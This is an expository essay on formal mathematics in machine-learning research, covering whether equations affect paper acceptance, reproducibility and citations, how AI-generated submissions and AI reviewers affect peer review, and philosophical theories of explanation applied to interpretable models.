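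Jung and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that "tables and equations enhance novelty and contribution", and they advise researchers with low-scoring papers to use both. Their own figures show no relation between equations and novelty. Even a correlation would not show that equations enhance anything, since papers with more of them may differ in topic or quality. They also used a program to extract equations from PDF files and capped the count at ten to limit the effect of its errors. Their method therefore treats a paper with ten equations the same as one with two hundred, and would miss any effect of far too much mathematics.

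*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) provides a second test, which measures acceptance directly. Its baseline is a simple statistical model that predicts whether a paper is accepted from dozens of countable properties. Each property gets a weight, which shows how much it matters when the others stay the same. On about 25,000 ICLR papers, the weight was +0.06 for the density of mathematical notation, +0.03 for the number of words such as "Theorem", "Lemma" and "Proof", and +0.47 for the length of the paper. A paper with one standard deviation more notation than an otherwise similar paper has about 6% better odds of acceptance, while the same difference in length (measured on a logarithmic scale) goes with about 60% better odds.

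Notation had a larger weight, +0.19, in a second set of about 84,000 papers from many conferences, but its labels are less reliable. Konan and colleagues treated a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template and did not appear in the proceedings. The accepted papers can also be versions that authors uploaded after review, so some of the extra notation may have been added after the decision.

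These studies suggest that the postdoc's advice was at most slightly right for the average paper. They can't show whether unneeded mathematics helps with reviewers, because neither study separates it from mathematics that a claim requires. A small average effect could also hide a benefit for papers that reviewers would otherwise call shallow and harm to others. Authors act on what they believe reviewers want, so they could keep adding unneeded mathematics even if that belief were false. Equations may also affect whether later readers cite the work or manage to reproduce it.

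### Formality as a costly signal

If reviewers do favour formal papers, their preference may be reasonable. Economists explain such preferences with the theory of signalling, in which a cue is informative because it takes effort to produce. Suppose that any author would work at most ten weeks to get a paper accepted, and that a section of theorems takes a strong researcher four weeks and a weak one fifteen. Only the strong researcher will write one. Reviewers who favour papers with theorems will then tend to pick strong researchers, even if the theorems have nothing to do with the papers' claims.

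Now suppose that a language model can produce a plausible section of theorems in an afternoon. Both researchers will include one, so reviewers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Reviewers could still learn something by checking whether the theorems are correct and relevant, but the signal was useful because it spared them that work. The theory predicts that reviewers should give the signal less weight as it becomes easier to produce.

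The evidence on whether this has happened concerns difficult prose, which is easier to measure than needless mathematics. Jung and colleagues used the Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and a larger share of long words. For ICLR 2017 to 2023, the index had a correlation of −0.034 with acceptance, a slight disadvantage for harder prose. For 2024 and 2025, whose authors could use ChatGPT, the correlation was +0.158. Shorter sentences also did better in those two years, so the preference seems to have been for longer words. On this evidence, the cue gained value just as it became easy to produce, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

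*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) disputes this. Jung and colleagues analysed the versions of papers now on the conference's website, but authors revise papers during and after review, and accepted papers are more likely to have changed. Zheng reconstructed the submitted abstracts, as far as the records allowed, and repeated the comparison. The earlier relation reversed, and the later one disappeared.

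Zheng also tried to find out whether the reviewers had changed or only the papers. He compared human scores with AI-written reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025, all generated in early 2025 by one family of models with one prompt. Because the AI reviewer's standards were the same for every year, a change that appears only in the human scores probably comes from the humans. In 2018 to 2020, an abstract with many long general words (at the 90th percentile) scored 0.075 standard deviations higher with human reviewers than a typical one. In 2023 to 2025, the advantage was 0.002. With the AI reviewer, the advantage was 0.109 in the first period and 0.094 in the second.

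This fits the theory better, and Zheng's comparison has better controls, though it covers only abstracts. But the advantage was already near zero at ICLR 2023, where papers were due before ChatGPT came out, so reviewers' tastes may have been changing for other reasons.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for statistical signs of AI assistance in the abstracts of preprints from many sciences. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without such signs, but a lower chance among papers with them. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern. These opposite trends could explain a weak average association across all papers. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that their detector is imperfect and that they have not shown cause and effect. Weaker researchers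 may have relied on AI more.

### When language models write the formalism

The discussion on the programming-languages mailing list began in March 2026 with a complaint about formal notation. Stephanie Balzer reported that she had repeatedly had to review submissions that seemed almost entirely AI-generated, though she had no proof. They were well written but meaningless, and they included proof sketches and inference rules, which researchers in that field write with a horizontal line between the premises and the conclusion. She could quickly see that such a paper made no sense, but still had to spend time checking and justifying her verdict. She worried that a reviewer in a hurry might accept one.

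Milano asked her colleagues to consider how an enthusiastic undergraduate might come to submit such a paper. The student has an idea and knows that papers on the subject contain a dense section of symbols, so the student has a model generate one. The student can't really read the symbols in either the published papers or the generated section. Milano suggested a standard reply that would explain the need for "parsimonious formalism" without mentioning AI. Reviewers could send it without reviewing the paper in detail, even at the risk of missing a good idea.

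Sterling agreed about the formalism but objected to treating the two problems as one. He thought an honest author who puts a real proof with a thousand cases in an appendix has written a bad appendix, while someone who submits a fabricated proof has tried to deceive the community. He and Milano both recommend Lean and Rocq, programs that check proofs mechanically. Sterling had to retract his first submission to a leading conference because of a serious mathematical error, and he learned Rocq to state and prove the result he had intended. A proof checker would catch a fabricated proof, but it can't check whether a valid theorem is relevant to the paper's main claim. As language models get better at writing valid proofs, judging relevance becomes harder for reviewers than judging validity.

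Machine-learning conferences have a similar problem, although their figures concern prose. At NeurIPS (2026), the chairs of the track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. The track required authors to write the text substantially themselves, and the chairs relied mainly on a commercial AI detector to find violations. They argue that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers the work of verifying it. The old signal did the reverse, because the author's extra work saved the reviewer time.

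The organisers of the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which is about the computations inside neural networks, used the same detector. They received 801 submissions, up from 320 at the workshop seven months earlier, and rejected 59 before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references included egregious fabrications. Although they were experts in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Papers that the detector marked as heavily AI-written were accepted much less often than the rest. But the detector measures how closely prose resembles a language model's, not how formal it is, so these figures can't show whether papers contain more needless mathematics than before.

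Language models also write some of the reviews, and they may keep rewarding signals that people have started to discount, as Zheng's AI reviewer did. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared ChatGPT's quality scores for 99,277 journal articles with results from a British national assessment by experts. In many subjects, complex language and length were more strongly related to ChatGPT's scores than to the experts'. They did not test cause and effect. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports an experiment where rewording a paper without changing its research content changed the outcome of AI-written reviews.

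People don't necessarily share these preferences. For *LLM-REVal* (2025), thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science compared the 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper over the human-written one. The annotators, who didn't know that a language model had written one paper in each pair, preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Because the pairs were selected this way, the result doesn't show how often people and AI reviewers disagree in general.

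At the workshop, 24 heavily AI-written papers had at least one review that the detector classed as human-written and one that it classed as AI-written. Scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average. The style of these papers may have led the models to score them higher, but reviewers who let a model write their reviews may also have been more lenient anyway.

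## What do equations cost readers, and when are they worth it?

People who want to use a paper's method have to work through its equations. Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, spent years turning other people's papers into code, mostly for a software library he was writing, and kept notes. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he used those notes to find out what the papers he had managed to reproduce had in common.

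### Rebuilding a method from the paper alone

The study covers 255 papers from 1984 to 2017, each with at least one new algorithm. Raff tried to reproduce each paper with his own code and left out any paper whose authors' code he had seen before he succeeded. He counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims. He succeeded with 162 papers and failed with 93.

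He then recorded 26 properties of each paper and tested each property separately. He was less likely to reproduce papers with more equations per page, and a relation this strong would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). He reproduced 66 of the 80 papers he classed as empirical but only 31 of the 84 he classed as theoretical, meaning they offered proofs or mathematical reasoning without much practical detail. Papers that combined theory with practical detail did nearly as well as the empirical ones, at 65 of 91.

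Readability was most strongly related to success. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole algorithm.

| Readings needed | Papers | Reproduced | Equations per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 (100%) | 2.25 |
| 2 or 3 | 78 | 70 (90%) | 3.78 |
| 4 or 5 | 57 | 33 (58%) | 3.60 |
| 6 or more | 75 | 14 (19%) | 3.91 |

Raff considered two reasons why equations might go with failure. They could make a paper harder to read, or they could come with harder algorithms. Equation density differed between levels of readability (p = 0.001) but not clearly between levels of difficulty (p = 0.239), so he blamed readability. Yet the only difference in density is between the papers he understood in one reading and all the others. Across the other three readability levels, the number of equations barely changes while the success rate falls from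 90% to 19%, so something else must account for most of the failures.

Both of his measures also have weaknesses. People naturally reread a paper when their code doesn't work, so the number of readings partly reflects the failure it is supposed to explain. He measured difficulty in lines of code, which he had to estimate if he never got a paper to work and it had no public code. A short program can depend on difficult mathematics, so the comparison doesn't rule out that harder ideas need more equations.

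Raff is also the only reader in the study. He writes that he took as few advanced mathematics courses as his degree allowed and came to rely on implementing algorithms as a crutch. Someone with more training might find the equations the easiest part of the same papers. His interests determined which papers he tried, and his success varied by subject. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods. He recalled unclear notation as one reason attempts failed. Other papers had too little mathematics for him, because they gave a loss function without its gradients. He had to derive the gradients himself, and his results didn't match.

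In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2021) used the same notes to study how long reproductions took. He could date 90 of his 162 successes. Half of these took less than about 54 days, but a few took years, which raised the average to 219 days. He treated each failure as an attempt that had run for the average time without succeeding yet. In a simple model that included all the properties together, equations had practically no relation to speed. In a more flexible model, the relation was curved, and papers with no equations took longer to reproduce than papers with some, up to about five per page. More proofs also went with faster reproduction, up to about one proof for every two pages.

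The times are in calendar days, so they include holidays and time spent on other projects. Raff also got the curve by applying a feature attribution method to his model, so it describes the model's predictions and not what would happen if an author deleted equations. But the curve is evidence against reading the earlier result as a case for leaving out equations entirely. Raff suggests putting the few equations readers need for the implementation in the main text and the full proofs in an appendix.

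### Do equations put off people who might cite the work?

In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted citations up to 2011 for all 649 papers that three leading ecology and evolution journals published in 1998. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. Citations from theoretical papers showed no overall decline.

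The estimated effect of appendix equations on citations was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, so equations in an appendix may still reduce citations. Fawcett and Higginson would prefer authors to add more explanation between equations. They suggest an appendix as a practical alternative for authors who lack the space, but warn that the main text may then gloss over assumptions that affect how readers should interpret the predictions.

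Several scientists wrote to the journal to object. In *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, Chitnis and Smith (2012) blamed readers' training. They also opposed moving equations to an appendix, where they said authors would put less effort into explaining them and reviewers would be less likely to check them.

Others questioned whether equations caused the lower citation counts. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, repeated the analysis but allowed the effect to differ between journals. This fitted the data better, and in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, papers with more equations received more citations. Gibbons also suggested that biologists may simply be less interested in theory, perhaps sensibly, since most proposed theories turn out to be wrong. In that case, they would cite theoretical papers less often even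 if those papers contained few equations. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, added that citations don't measure understanding. The paper on BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations, yet biologists commonly confuse BLAST scores with p-values.

Researchers disagree about whether equations reduce citations among physicists, who have more mathematical training. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, plotted citations for the first 1,000 articles in each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters* and concluded that equations had no significant effect. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, ran a regression on the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer and colleagues (2016)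 replied in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* that the data were too noisy to attribute the difference to mathematics.

Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger statistical argument, because average citations can fall as equation density rises even when individual papers vary enormously. But they also predict that halving the density of equations in 45 of the physics papers would have gained those papers 476 citations in total. That prediction assumes that equations cause the drop in citations, which Gibbons and Fernandes had disputed, and nobody in the debate tested this by giving readers the same paper with more or fewer equations.

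### What formality is good for

Leaving out the mathematics can make a model hard to build on. Smith and other colleagues once described a model of immunity to malaria entirely in analogies. Chitnis and Smith have not been able to translate it into a formal description, and they call it essentially useless as a basis for further work. Readers may find such a model easy to follow, but they can't work out what it predicts in a new case or whether a result contradicts it.

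Writing a claim formally forces the author to decide such things, and this often exposes an assumption. An author can write "the model's average error" without thinking about which patients the average includes, but the correct formula in the earlier hospital passage had to state that it covered only patients with complete records.

Exact claims can also be combined. Suppose one study shows that a model fails to flag at most 5% of a hospital's high-risk patients, and another shows that a treatment fails for at most 10% of the same patients. Then at most 15% of them will either go unflagged or not respond to the treatment, even if the two problems are related. If the studies had reported only that the model "rarely misses" patients and that the treatment "usually works", readers couldn't calculate a combined figure. Stating the claims formally also makes it clear that readers should check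 whether both studies cover the same patients before adding the percentages.

An exact statement also makes an error easier to find, as the faulty proof for Adam showed. Rocq, the proof assistant that Sterling learned after retracting his paper, checks for errors mechanically. The author writes every definition, the theorem and each step of the argument in a formal language, and the program rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones. If the author has relied on an unstated assumption, the proof can't continue past the step that needs it. Sterling thinks these tools can help young researchers whose ambitions exceed their abilities. More formality solved his problem, but unlike a spurious theorem, his formal proof helped establish the result he wanted to publish.

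### The argument over alchemy

Researchers have long disagreed about how much formal mathematics machine learning needs. In 1995 Leo Breiman, a statistician who had worked on theory for much of his career, wrote an essay called "Reflections after Refereeing Papers for NIPS" (the conference is now called NeurIPS). The blog post *To theory or not to theory* (2008) quotes him as saying that the fields concerned "would be better off with far fewer theorems" and more scientific inquiry and engineering.

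In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won the same conference's Test of Time award. In his speech, Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy", by which he meant that it relied more and more on tricks that work well but that nobody properly understands. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the speech, compares this with cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman.

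In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. By his account, the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because their non-convex losses came with no guarantees. Researchers worked instead on methods they could prove things about, which he compared to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

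If LeCun is right about the history, the preference for theorems held back neural networks, which harmed the field far more than slow reading does. Small datasets and weak computers may also have held networks back, though, and his examples don't show that theory is useless once researchers have it. LeCun didn't think it was useless, and he was organising a workshop on the theory of deep learning at the time.

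LeCun was also replying to a demand that Rahimi and Recht say they hadn't made. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explain that by rigour they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, and to prove simple theorems, instead of trying things until one beats a benchmark. One of their examples was batch normalisation, which they admired but thought nobody understood. The experiment in which Santurkar and colleagues added noise after normalisation, published a year later, is the kind of work they were asking for. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much effort the field should spend on explaining methods that already work.

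Olteanu, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, go further and argue that rigour requires more than applying methods correctly. They also ask what background knowledge led researchers to a problem, which norms and beliefs influenced the work, how clearly the researchers define their concepts, what they report, and how well the evidence supports their conclusions. On this view, a paper with a flawless proof about "interpretable" models still lacks rigour if its authors conclude from the proof that doctors will understand the models.

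Higher standards also have drawbacks, and Lipton and Steinhardt discuss several that readers of their drafts raised. A fast, untidy research process might make more progress than a slow, careful one. For example, a breakthrough paper on image classification combined several techniques without testing each separately. Some later turned out to be unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive and the results so important that waiting might have been a mistake. Strict reviewers might also reject original ideas, which tend to be speculative, and perhaps the people who invent methods needn't be the ones who explain them. Lipton and Steinhardt accept these points but reply that their advice often takes only a few extra days to follow, and that authors should set it aside if they can't otherwise share an idea. None of these objections justifies unneeded mathematics, since leaving out a spurious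 theorem saves time.

### A test for a theorem

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation themselves, either to make a prediction or to get a system to work. They think this helps to show whether a theorem conveys an insight or is there to please reviewers. A reader can put much the same question to a published theorem in three steps:

1. List the assumptions and check whether they hold in the cases the paper is about.
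2. Find the sentence in the abstract or introduction that the theorem is meant to support, and work out what else must be true for that sentence to follow.
3. Imagine the paper without the theorem and ask what its authors could no longer claim.

The last step resembles a test for algorithms that Rahimi and colleagues proposed in 2018, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*. They suggested deleting one part at a time to see whether the rest still works. Adam would have passed this test because its experiments stand without the theorem, which also means the test would have shown the theorem to be unnecessary.

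A more recent case is harder to judge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study why language models produce confident falsehoods. Their theorem begins with a finite set of possible strings of text, each of which is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid strings and E the set of errors. The training text comes from a source that produces only valid strings. The theorem then relates writing to an easier task, which is to judge whether a given string is valid. To turn the model into a judge, accept a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Half of the test strings come from the source of the training text and half are errors picked at random. In its basic form, the theorem is

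err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is how often the judge is wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and the total the source gives them.

The proof adds up probabilities. Each error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than that to the model's error rate. If the judge rejects strings that the source often produces, the model must also put a lot of probability on rejected strings, give or take δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can be on valid strings, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest is on errors.

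Suppose the model has to state a person's birthday, and nothing it has seen reveals the date. Of the 365 possible answers, 364 are errors. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge is right about all the errors and wrong about the true date, so err_iiv is one half. The judge accepts no strings, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

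If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, a model that always gives it makes no errors, and the theorem still holds. The only accepted string is then "I don't know", which has probability 1 under the model and 0 under the source, because the source always states the date. That makes δ equal to 1, and the lower bound on errors drops below zero.

The assumptions are therefore weak, and the result depends mostly on the terms on the right and on what counts as an error. If the training text never mentions cats, someone could define every sentence about cats as an error, and the theorem would still be true. Similarly, *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is anything that the source of the training documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia,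 even a true one. The 2025 theorem applies to falsehoods only if the reader puts them into E, which is a reasonable choice but not part of the proof.

The theorem is meant to support the claim that the objectives of training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. For this to follow, δ has to be small and the judge has to be wrong fairly often. The usual training objective pushes δ down, because if the two totals differ, shifting probability between accepted and rejected strings would bring the model closer to the training text. The judge will often be wrong about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. But developers usually train a model further after this stage, and if it learns to answer "I don't know", δ can grow. Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis also applies to models that reason or search for documents. The inequality does hold for those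 models, but it may only show that their error rate is at least zero.

Without the theorem, the paper would still have its examples, such as three popular chatbots that all got the title and year of Kalai's dissertation wrong, and readers might still believe that models guess when they haven't learned something. But Kalai and colleagues would lose their best reason for thinking that the problem doesn't depend on a particular network design, since they prove the theorem without specifying one. They would also lose an exact account of the two ways a model can avoid errors: getting better at telling valid strings from invalid ones, or departing from the probabilities in its training text. An engineer could use the theorem to predict that a model trained only to imitate text will often get arbitrary facts wrong, but not to estimate how often a finished chatbot will get them wrong.

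## What could count as an explanation of a model?

A model can be simple enough to work out by hand and still have several explanations. Suppose a lender gives every loan applicant a score:

score = 4 × income − 6 × missed payments + years as a customer

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars a year, and years as a customer are capped at three. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant has an income of 3, one missed payment and two years as a customer. She scores 12 − 6 + 2 = 8, so the lender refuses her.

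### Five true answers

If she asks why, the lender could give her any of these answers:

| Answer | What it tells her |
|---|---|
| The formula, the cutoff and her three figures | How the model reached its decision |
| Compared with the average applicant, she lost 4 points for her income and 3 for her missed payment, and her years as a customer made no difference | What set her apart from other applicants |
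| With no missed payment, she would have scored 14 | What change would have reversed the decision |
| Her income and her missed payment settled the matter | Which facts were enough for a refusal |
| The lender learned the weights from old loans, in which a missed payment went with as much extra risk as $15,000 less income | Why a missed payment costs so many points |

The comparison with the average applicant is a feature attribution. That applicant has an income of 4, half a missed payment and two years as a customer, for a score of 15 points, 7 more than hers. Her income accounts for 4 × (3 − 4) = −4 points of the difference, and her missed payment for −6 × (1 − 0.5) = −3. A different comparison would give different numbers. Compared with someone who has the same income and years as a customer but no missed payments, she lost 6 points for her missed payment and none for her income.

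The score of 14 is a counterfactual explanation, but not the only one. An income of 3.5 would have brought her score to exactly 10, so she can't conclude that the missed payment was the only obstacle.

The claim that two facts determined the result is an abductive explanation, which gives a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the result. Her income and missed payment come to 6 points, and even three years as a customer would raise the total only to 9. Neither fact is enough alone, because an income of 3 with no missed payments gives at least 12 points, and one missed payment with an income of 4 gives at least 10.

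In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) complained that researchers had largely forgotten explanations of how a model came to be as it is. They mention an image-recognition system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels the system relied on covers only that mistake, while an account of how training led to the mistake may show where else the system will go wrong.

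All five answers are true, even though her years as a customer seem both to matter and not to matter. They count in the formula, but she has exactly the average number, and a third year wouldn't have changed the decision. Someone with an income of 3.5, one missed payment and one year as a customer scores 9, and for that person another year would change it. *GFGE* points out that someone who asks for an explanation may want a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a general pattern.

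The lender can't learn from any of these answers whether this applicant would have repaid the loan. The history of the weights comes closest, but it only shows a pattern in old loans.

### What philosophers have meant by an explanation

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what makes an answer an explanation, but *Explanation from Specification* (2020) notes that none is generally accepted. In many of the older theories, philosophers look for an "objective relationship" between an explanation and the thing explained, a phrase *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) quotes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

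In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the circumstances of the case. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) writes that for Hempel both the explanation and the statement of what happened must be true. If we treat the lender's formula as a law, the calculation that gives 8 explains the refusal in this sense.

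The best-known objection, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, is about a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. Anyone who knows the pole's height and the sun's angle can deduce the shadow's length, and this seems to explain it. But the same laws let someone deduce the pole's height from the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. Similarly, someone can use the lender's formula to deduce from a score of 8, an income of 3 and two years as a customer that the applicant missed one payment, but her score doesn't explain why she missed it.

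James Woodward avoids this problem by asking what would happen if someone intervened. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but stretching the shadow with a low lamp wouldn't make the pole grow. Similarly, changing the number of missed payments on the applicant's file changes her score, but typing over the score doesn't change the number of missed payments. One objection is that the theory is circular, because intervening means causing something. Woodward accepts that he hasn't reduced causation to anything simpler. Another objection is that some explanations don't seem to be causal. For example, arithmetic explains why a parent can't share 23 sweets equally among three children.

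The more practical difficulty for the lender is that interventions reveal too many causes. A higher income would have reversed the decision, and so would a clean record or a lower cutoff. All of these are causes under the theory, but it has no rule for choosing which to mention.

Other philosophers hold that explaining something means showing how its parts produce it. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whose account appears in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), recommend breaking a system into operations and finding the part that performs each one. The operations in the lender's mechanism are multiplying, adding, subtracting and comparing the result with 10. The usual objection is that this doesn't settle how much detail to give. Sheh and Monteath point out that any ordinary program could "explain" itself by printing the contents of its memory at every step. The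 printout would be accurate, but hardly anyone could use it.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that context decides what counts as an explanation. In his theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and the question includes the alternatives the asker has in mind and the kind of fact the asker considers relevant. He invented a story in which a man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace, so that the shadow helps to explain the tower's height. One can reply that the man's wish, not the shadow, explains the height. A more serious objection, raised by Philip Kitcher and Salmon, is that van Fraassen puts no limit on what can be relevant. If an applicant believes in astrology, her star sign could count as an explanation of the refusal.

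*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. Miller concludes that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, which he calls the fact and the foil. They expect one or two causes that suit what they already know, and rarely want a complete list. In his example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the asker expected her to leave it closed, but a bad one if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

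The loan applicant's question also depends on its foil. Suppose her sister has the same income and has also been a customer for two years, but has no missed payments. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her sister, the answer is her missed payment, and her income is irrelevant. Now suppose the lender approved her a year ago, when she already had the missed payment but earned 4 and so scored 16 − 6 + 1 = 11. If she asks why the lender refused her this time, the answer is that her income fell.

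According to Miller, most researchers in this area think every why-question has a foil, but Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They say people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and then want the unbroken chain of causes. In practice, people often leave the foil unstated, so a lender who guesses it wrong may give a true answer to a question the applicant didn't ask.

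### Transparent models and added explanations

Machine-learning researchers mostly began studying explanation without using these theories. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) cites a check of one reading list on explainable AI, which found that none of the listed papers drew on social science research on explanation.

Lipton's *Mythos* divides the meanings of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and after-the-fact explanation, which may not reveal how it works. The lender's formula is transparent because anyone can work through it and understand what each feature means. A lender with a secret neural network could still find counterfactuals by changing an applicant's figures and running the network again.

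Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions after the fact, since nobody can trace a decision through their brain. He is cautious about such explanations because colleges and employers have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination. Developers who tune a system's explanations until people are satisfied could end up with explanations that are equally plausible and misleading.

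Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and propose to define it separately for different tasks. In their view, people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Software that sorts post or prevents aircraft collisions doesn't need to give any, either because its mistakes do little harm or because people have tested it thoroughly. But a lender who wants to be fair can't list every kind of unfairness in advance, so someone has to examine the reasons for the model's decisions.

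On this approach, the evidence has to match the claim. A researcher who claims that an explanation helps loan officers catch wrongful refusals should test whether the officers catch more of them with it. For a more general claim, asking ordinary people to predict the model's output, or to say what would change it, may be enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a formal measure, such as the number of non-zero weights, mainly where experiments have already shown that it tracks what people can understand. The disadvantage is that a result for loan officers may not carry over to applicants.

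Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants to avoid added explanations when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She criticizes the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and calling it an explanation. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful one would be the same as the original model and could replace it. A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten.

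A copy can make almost the same predictions as the original model and still misrepresent how it works. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. In her data, age and criminal history were both correlated with race, so a copy that used race could make nearly the same predictions. Its explanation would be that the original predicts an arrest because the person is black, even though the original doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

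Her alternative is a model that people can read. One of her examples has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. The algorithm that found the rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

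share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. This defines simplicity exactly, but Rudin doesn't offer it as a definition of interpretability. She thinks no single definition can work for all purposes, because what makes a model understandable differs from field to field.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. The statement that the loan applicant would have scored 14 with a clean record is exactly true, although it reveals little of the formula. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and because a counterfactual doesn't help a judge or lender take account of facts missing from the file. The applicant also can't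 undo a missed payment.

Rudin also calls it a myth that simpler models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data. But most of her evidence comes from data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does, so her advice doesn't help people who want to understand one.

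Mittelstadt and colleagues see some value in simplified copies if people treat them like scientific models. Newton's physics is good enough for most engineering, but it fails at very large and very small scales, and engineers know this. A simplified model of a network is useful to someone who knows where it fails. For example, another year as a customer adds a point to the lender's score for someone who has been a customer for one or two years. Someone who took this as a general rule would expect a ten-year customer to get ten points, but the maximum is three. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers seldom test where their approximations fail, so the people who receive them can't know either.

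Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that a feature's contribution has no meaning until someone specifies what it is being compared to. To measure how much an applicant's salary affected a loan decision, one needs another salary for comparison, and it is unclear which to choose. With photographs, researchers have to replace pixels with something, and if they use grey, any pixel that was already grey will seem to have had no effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore favour contrastive explanations, which developers can calculate exactly, but warn that a single contrast may not be the one the person cares about.

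### Is the demand for explanations misplaced?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges the belief that opaque models are a problem in themselves. Definitions of interpretability tend to rely on the equally unclear word "understandable", and don't specify whether people should understand the prediction, the process behind it or the justification for it. An account of what caused a prediction may not justify it. Krishnan compares such an account to asking people why they gave an answer and hearing "how their neurons are firing" (quoted in Pedeferri, 2021).

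Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness or reliability, and should pursue those goals by whatever means work best. A lender could check for discrimination by comparing refusal rates between groups, and for reliability by counting how many approved applicants repay. Grote takes a similar view of models used in medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem only to the extent that it makes a model less likely to work elsewhere or leads doctors to make worse decisions with it.

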